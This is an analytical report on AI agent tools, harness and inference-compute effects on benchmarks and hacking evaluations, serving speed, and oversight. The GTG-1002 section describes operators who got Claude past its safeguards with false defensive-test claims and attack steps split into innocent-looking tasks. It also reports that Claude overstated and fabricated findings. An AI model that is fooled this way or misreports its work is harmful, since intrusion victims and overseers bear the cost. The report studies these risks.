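*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest study of agent tools so far. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, and covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a user's mark of interest, and added entries from Smithery, a public registry. From these 73,338 candidates, he removed duplicates and projects without stars, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard anything that wasn't an MCP server, which left 19,388 servers.

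The same language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, such as calculators, which analyse data; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of these labels. They agreed with only 72% of a second set of labels, which separated narrow tools from general ones such as a browser or a command line.

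About 36% of the tools can act, 51% read and 13% analyse, but people install the action tools much more often. Stein had monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers, and the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, the institute's own summary, gives the starting share as 24%, which hardly changes the trend. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer account for most of the growth.

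General tools grew more slowly, from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that let agents act. Agents are therefore gaining the power to act mostly where their actions are hardest to predict. Total downloads grew faster still, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

The download figures, though, are better evidence of what developers let agents do than of what agents actually did. A download shows only that someone installed a server, perhaps to try it out, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool for reading files and one for deleting them, both are counted as used, even if the agent never deletes anything. The figures also leave out private tools inside companies and ready-made connections in products such as ChatGPT.

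Most of this activity is in software development, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US survey in which workers rated the consequences of their decisions. Most action tools belong to occupations with medium stakes, such as managing computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to cover the less critical tasks. For example, a medical tool might process images but not authorise a prescription. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

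AI agents also help write the tools. Among new servers, the share with clear traces of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People still publish and install these servers, but an agent that can write code may be able to make a missing tool during a task. A list of the tools its owner installed would then understate what it can do. Stein expects his method to stop being useful if agents commonly make their own tools.

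### The harness also changes how well a model performs

The software around a model, called a harness, can give it new ways to act and can also make it better or worse at a task. A clear recent example is the performance of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3. This test uses unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations before they overflow.

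| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, came from different effort settings, but the gap was still 36 points when both used maximum effort. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time in the Provider Adapter.

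OpenAI had found a likely explanation two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest the same explanation.

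ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its maker's own features, so neither score is Astra's "true" ability. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The harness that customers or attackers will use is more relevant to a risk assessment.

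### How tools reduce errors

Some tools make harmful mistakes less likely. Without tools, a model can only answer from its training and the text it is given. With a search tool, it can look up a current price instead of guessing, and with a command line, it can test a program before giving it to the user.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that logs every observation and action and lets the model search the log with code. *PRO-LONG* (2026) presents the harness as a way to keep a model coherent over long tasks. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game, so it could correct mistakes about the rules before relying on them further.

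Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for another model, Claude Opus 5. With a command line, text search and file tools, the model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, checked the results and changed its strategy when a move failed. Its official score without such tools is 30.16%. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because the 99.95% is a software supplier's figure for its own product and the public demonstration set also has 25 games.

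Checking does not always help, and some ways of supplying facts work better than others. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether language models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five different harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to find the rules through a search tool. Deepseek-v4.1-flash showed no significant difference between harnesses. A search tool gives access to the right rule, but the model still has to look for it and recognise that it applies.

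Other comparisons find that the effect depends on the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models in two harnesses and found that neither was consistently better. *BankerToolBench* (2026) compared three harnesses and found only a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work, although running times differed substantially.

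Some of the reported gaps may be partly due to chance or to how the harness was connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that researchers often run each pairing just once, so they can't tell a real effect from the variation between two identical runs. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. ARC Prize's result is less likely to be due to chance, because the gap appears at all six effort settings.

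The same tool often brings both benefits and dangers. A web search that corrects an outdated price can also return a hostile instruction, and a command line can help a programmer test a repair or a criminal test an attack. Reducing an agent's errors makes it safer on harmless tasks but more dangerous on harmful ones.

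## How much more can a trained model do with more computing power?

A developer can improve an agent's results by letting it use more inference compute, without retraining the model or adding a tool. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes using the extra compute for either one longer attempt or several separate attempts.

In a longer attempt, an agent debugging a program can reason more before each step, take more steps, test its fix and go back if the test fails. Eventually it fills its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the oldest messages with a summary, and the agent loses any details the summary leaves out. With separate attempts, the agent starts afresh each time, which helps if it tends to settle early on a wrong idea. The model's weights stay the same in both cases, whether the improvement is called a gain in capability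 or the effect of an affordance.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt will probably succeed if it can try many times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. With 100 attempts, it rises to 87%. The agent needs 50 attempts on average to succeed once, which would cost about $500 at $10 an attempt.

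The formula can be badly wrong when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts on a set of 100 tasks. If it has the same 2% chance on every task, it will solve about 64 of them with 50 attempts at each. If it always solves two tasks and has no chance at the other 98, it will still solve only two.

Attempts can also depend on each other. A security team that notices the first attack may block the next 49, and an error in the agent's instructions spoils every run. Finally, extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. An intruder knows when a password works, and a programmer can run tests, but a patient with 50 different diagnoses may be no better off than a patient with one.

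### An experiment on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, measured the effect of both longer and repeated attempts in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, which test hacking, the researchers reused earlier AISI results from ten models on one and five on the other. Token budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run.

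The models in the main experiment all used the same simple harness, which summarised older messages once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. They could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In five runs of each task, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In another five, it was told whether the answer was right, or how many points it had earned on the medical test, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. To save tokens, the harness also stopped a run when a separate model judged that at least the last three answers were the same.

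The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the range that published tests usually allow to the researchers' own limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the increases differed greatly in size.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the experiment | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
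| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible only because the budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, it is closer to the gain on FrontierMath than to the gain on SWE-Bench Pro. These rates are rough because McFadyen and colleagues estimated the usual budget for both software benchmarks from limits on time or the number of turns, and because FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also have margins of 10 to 11 points either way, which suggests that some models gained far more than others.

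The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, because most of that range is below the largest budgets that published software tests already allow.

### Where the gains stop

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If y(b) is the score at budget b, the rate of improvement at the limit is:

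g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here, g is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in computing power. A curve counted as flat when g was below 1, meaning the last doubling had added less than about 0.3 points.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens on the 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On HealthBench, every model's score had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off earlier, while newer models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models' scores leveled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

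The results probably differ because the model could check its work in some tests but not in others. A command line returns an error when a program fails, and the model can use more tokens to fix it. In the medical test, the model had no tools and could rely only on its own judgement. But a flat curve only shows that extra tokens didn't help a model in one harness. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and a better harness might make use of tokens that theirs wasted.

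Feedback had the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Between the first answer and the last, the share of solved questions rose by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share rose by 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on eventual success. Part of the exam result is an artifact of the test, because people trying to answer an open question have no examiner to reject wrong answers, but such feedback is realistic for hacking and programming.

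The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### One long attempt or ten short ones?

The same total budget allows either one long run or ten runs, each a tenth as long. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the limit for each benchmark, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

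| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where a model can give a complete answer in a few thousand tokens. On the others, a run needs many steps to make progress, so short runs help only when the total budget is large. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its percentages here are the share of answers that scored above a fixed threshold.

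The exam result also shows how far off the simple formula can be. At 64,000 tokens, a single run already solved about 30% of the questions. If every question had a 30% chance of being solved in each run, ten runs would solve 97% of them. Ten runs of 500,000 tokens each solved only 61%, so the questions must vary widely in difficulty, with many that the models had almost no chance of answering.

The formula also applies to grading errors. A language model graded the exam answers, and McFadyen and colleagues worried that with enough attempts it would eventually accept a wrong one. When they checked its grades against two stronger models, it had accepted 1 wrong answer in 2,186, or about 0.05%. Over ten independent attempts, that adds at most 0.5 points to the score, far less than the 19 points gained. In addition, 96% of the grader's disagreements with the stronger models were on 3 of the 20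 questions checked, so repeated attempts gave it fewer independent chances to make a mistake than the formula assumes.

### Why newer models gain more

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports work with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills. Until late 2025, larger token budgets mostly added cost and rarely changed the results of such tests, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

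McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs on all six benchmarks compared, which excluded the single-task range. They also solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, and needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six. The extra budget therefore helps mainly because newer models can solve harder tasks and solve them more often, and less because they use tokens more efficiently.

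Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across several short runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend towards larger gains has exceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, newer models did not clearly gain more from each additional token once they had begun to solve tasks. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

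### Hacking tests and what they cost

In the work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points but took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

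These tasks test single skills, whereas the cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, and its performance was still improving at the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI found that no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

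The network had no active defenders, and agents paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This range had no human defenders either. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

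| Test | Model | Budget or use per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | several | up to 50 million tokens | about $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular's tasks | several | up to 1,000 turns | under $1 to nearly $100 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100 million tokens | about $85 |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | 100 million tokens | about $46 |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million tokens | $1.19 |
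| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 73.1 million tokens (median) | $168 (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours (median) | $429 (median) |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its costs for The Last Ones on advertised prices. For the price of one run with Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker could buy about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.6. If its chance of finishing is close to zero, 71 runs are little more useful than one. Its lower price matters much more on easier tasks. On tasks where both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

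### What a failed test shows

A model given a small token budget may fail a test only because the budget ran out, especially if the task is long. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. It found that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. The number varies widely between tasks, and AISI has not yet published the full analysis. But if the pattern holds, a fixed token limit cuts off the long tasks that would show how much a model can do on its own.

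Testing with a low token limit also distorts estimates of progress. AISI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

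A tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by recording why each run ended. On TerminalBench without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that 34% of runs used up their tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens alone would probably not have made many of those runs succeed, although a different harness might have.

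The number of runs also matters. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each run, and the runs are independent. A tester who runs it five times has a 90% chance of seeing no success. A criminal group with $10,000 to spend at $85 a run can afford 117 runs, which gives it a 91% chance of at least one success. After five failures in a row, the tester can rule out only success rates above 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

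### Whose budget should a tester use?

The Code of Practice requires a company to match relevant attackers, so the company must first decide which attackers are relevant. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve over a range of budgets, showing what could be done by people with few resources at the lower end and by a well-funded group at the upper end.

A realistic test of what an ordinary user could do would use the budget and harness of the product the company sells. A criminal group is more likely to compare costs with expected earnings. For this comparison, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly into runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests testing at a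 budget near the one where this cost is lowest. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it could understate the danger from an attacker who wants one particular target and will pay far more than the minimum.

A state could pay for thousands of runs and hire engineers to build a better harness, retrain a model whose weights it has, and steer the agent when it gets stuck. A larger token budget reproduces only part of that. For some attacks, though, a state's greater wealth gives it little advantage. The median successful run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest cost about $50. Many private individuals could afford that, but they would need access to a version of the model without its safeguards.

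Governments and the biggest developers, at least, can also afford large tests. Running each of 71 tasks five times costs about $3,550 per model at $10 a run. But at Claude Opus prices, a run of 1 billion tokens would cost $850, and the same set of runs would cost about $300,000.

AISI still measures time horizons with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens because this keeps results comparable over the years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what these models can do, so the horizons are useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

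### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce risks from AI, compared in November 2025 what eight developers had reported about elicitation. It found relevant information for three of them:

- Anthropic reported flexible token limits in hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results over five attempts in virology tests.
- OpenAI reported results over 12 attempts in hacking tests of GPT-5. It also described special training, harnesses and prompts, but did not specify which tests used them.
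- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For tests of AI research, it gave results for 43 runs of 45 minutes and for 16 runs of two hours, which come to about the same total time.

The entry is "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done such work without publishing it, but then outsiders cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or the test. Since then, Meta has published a 2026 safety report on its Muse Spark model, which McFadyen and colleagues cite among the evidence that more inference compute improves performance on difficult tests.

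They also made a more recent and broader check of 61 publications, including developers' own documents, papers and public leaderboards, that report results on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not say how many runs each task had. Most of the publications concern ordinary performance rather than safety, but the gaps mean readers often can't tell whether two published scores come from comparable tests.

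### Budgets that nobody has tested yet

Whatever budget a tester uses, someone may later use a larger one. Prices per token fall, so an agent that costs $850 to run today may be cheap in a few years. One might therefore argue that a tester can never say anything reliable about the most a model can do.

According to Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have improved with longer reasoning only up to about the length they had used in training. A tester who knew that length could find such a model's ceiling. Tillman argues that some newer models keep improving when given well over the computing power they used per task in training, which he calls compute extrapolation. He thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

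Tillman proposes two measures, the ceiling and the slope. Both are defined relative to N, a level of computing power per task that training almost never exceeded. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. Tillman suspects that it may be 1,000 or more, or may not exist. The slope is the model's actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted by extending its performance curve from below N. If the curve predicts a gain of 20 points at 100 times N and the model gains 8, the slope is 0.4. Outsiders can seldom calculate either measure, because developers do not publish how much computing power they used per task in training.

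The objection rules out a guarantee for all budgets, but a tester can still check whether the curve has flattened. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks, and on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Forecasts work better with some measures than others. On The Last Ones, no run finished on any budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who plotted only finished attacks would have seen a flat line and had no warning. The average number of completed steps was already rising at much smaller budgets.

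Even a good forecast holds only for the harness and the range of computing budgets used to make it. A developer could require new tests for any larger budget, but this works only while the developer controls how much computing power people use. It cannot control this once they have downloaded the weights.

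## What changes when a model works faster or in many copies?

A token budget limits how much a model may read and write, but not how quickly it works or how many copies share the job. Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through a chain of steps that each depend on the last, such as finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Parallel copies work at the same time on different jobs, or on different parts of one job. Copies can split up the work of translating 10,000 emails, but finishing one difficult proof by noon requires serial speed.

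### Why faster tokens cost more

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the weights from memory. Providers process requests in batches so that many users share each reading of the weights. But the chips must also read each request's stored context, so a larger batch makes every user wait longer for the next token.

Suppose reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and each request in the batch adds 0.1 milliseconds. Generating one token for each of B requests then takes 10 + 0.1B milliseconds.

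| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 ms | 9 | 9,091 |

Cutting the batch from 100 requests to 10 gives each user tokens 1.8 times as fast, but each token costs 5.5 times as much because the same chips produce far fewer tokens overall. No user can get more than 100 tokens a second on this hardware, because the chips must read all the model's weights even for a single request.

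A provider can run a model faster by dividing its weights among more chips, which read their parts at the same time. But the chips have to exchange results for every token, which takes time. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the limits set by arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can read per second), network bandwidth and network latency (the delay before a message arrives) to find the batch size and division of work that give the highest speed at each price. According to Epoch AI's summary of this work, also titled *Inference Economics of Language Models*, latency is a critical bottleneck for fast serving, although people discuss network bandwidth more often.

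Software can also make a model faster. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses together. Finn, in *The economics of speculative decoding*, explains that correct guesses save time and wrong ones add no time, at least in models that use all their weights for every token.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer fast modes with about 2.5 times the usual speed for 6 times the price, according to Solmaz's notes on a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope. Pope attributes the difference mainly to batch size. Special hardware can increase speed much more. *The Economics of LLM Inference*, by mlechner, reports that OpenAI offers a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model at 1,000 tokens a second on very large chips from Cerebras that have memory on the chip itself.

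At these prices, anyone without a deadline gets more work for their money by running more copies than by running one copy faster. If a job costs $50 at ordinary speed, $300 buys either that job done 2.5 times as fast or six such jobs run at once.

### A job of two million tokens

Suppose an agent has to write two million tokens to complete a job, and an ordinary service produces 50 tokens a second. The agent also spends 20 minutes waiting for its tools, for example while a test runs or a website responds, and faster chips don't shorten this wait.

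| Tokens per second | Time spent writing | Total time with tools | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 h 7 min | 11 h 27 min | – |
| 125 (a fast mode) | 4 h 27 min | 4 h 47 min | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 33 min | 53 min | 13 times |
| No limit | 0 | 20 min | 34 times |

Writing 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 13 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is:

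S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here, the model's own work takes up about 97% of the original time (f ≈ 0.97) and becomes 20 times faster (s = 20), so the whole job becomes about 13 times faster (S ≈ 13). However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), or about 34 in this case. If the tools took five hours instead of 20 minutes, the model at 1,000 tokens a second would finish the job only 2.9 times as fast as at its original speed.

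Amdahl's law also limits how much faster copies can finish a job when only part of it can be divided among them. If 90% of a job can be divided, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one copy, and a thousand copies only 9.9 times as fast. A search of a million files for passwords can be divided almost completely, but an attack in which each step reveals the next cannot. Copies therefore help more with attacking many victims than with attacking one victim sooner.

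The long reasoning that improves a model's results also uses computing power that could run more copies or run them faster. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies, and that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Ord concludes that this would reduce the immediate impact of a powerful new model. This limit would do little to protect a single victim, since one attack doesn't require millions of copies.

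### Less time to notice and stop

Speed can increase harm even if the model gains no new ability. Suppose an agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes a customer record every ten seconds. If someone notices after 30 minutes, 180 records are gone. An agent that makes the same mistake 20 times as fast deletes 3,600 in that time. The total damage is the rate of harmful actions multiplied by the harm of each one and the time before someone responds.

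Other harms come only at the end of a job, so someone can prevent them by intervening before it finishes. If the two-million-token job is a break-in that starts at 10 p.m., it would end at 9:27 the next morning at ordinary speed. A security team that arrives at nine would have 27 minutes to stop it. At 1,000 tokens a second, the break-in would end at 10:53 p.m. Finishing even sooner would make no difference to this team, but it could matter to one with staff on duty at night.

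In the Code of Practice's description of systemic risks, Samwald and colleagues list "high velocity" as one of six characteristics that can contribute to making a risk systemic, meaning that the risk could materialise so rapidly that it outpaces mitigations. The list also includes harms that are difficult to reverse. Such harms, for example a leak of private files, are worse when they happen too fast for anyone to stop.

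The speed of automated action caused problems in financial markets before it did with language models. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down steeply, and they recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Few people could have understood what was happening in time to act. An automatic five-second pause in trading a key futures contract helped stop the fall. The trading programs followed fairly simple rules, so fast automated action can be dangerous even when the systems involved aren't very intelligent.

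Speed also makes it harder for people to review what an agent does. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in five or six tokens a second. A model writing 50 tokens a second is about nine times as fast as that, and one writing 1,000 is about 180 times as fast. The reviewer must then rely on a summary, check a sample or approve the work unread.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that experienced users of Claude Code increasingly let it run without approving its actions by hand. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Some users may have good reason to trust the agent more, and others may just be tired of clicking "approve", but the approval rate doesn't show which.

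### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known attack involving both speed and multiple copies of a model. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

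The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. It gave these tasks to different copies of Claude and collected the results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, so the group's developers worked mainly on connecting them.

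Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. This division of labour let a few people supervise many attacks at once.

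Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which used up some of the time they had saved.

At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Some later accounts exaggerate this. The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*, for example, reports thousands of requests per second. Even the correct rate is hard to interpret, because it depends on both how fast each copy works and how many copies are running. Sixty copies that each make a request every 20 seconds make three requests per second in total, though no single copy is especially fast. Anthropic does not report how many copies were running. It also treats the rate as proof that the model worked autonomously. The rate does rule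 out a person typing each request, but an ordinary script can send requests just as quickly.

Outsiders were sceptical of the report as a whole. The Stack quotes a security consultant who complained that the report offered no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attacker, and called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people seeking regulatory capture were exploiting fears of such attacks. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts questioned how autonomous the operation was, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* raises similar doubts.

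LeCun worked for a competitor, and he attacked Anthropic's motives more than its evidence. The missing technical details are a more serious problem, because without them nobody outside the company can check the 80 to 90% figure. Still, Anthropic had access to the logs and published failures that made its product look unreliable as well as dangerous. The case is reasonable evidence that agents can help a group attack dozens of organisations in parallel. It is weak evidence about the exact share of the work the AI did, and it doesn't show that the successful intrusions depended on speed.

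### What copies add

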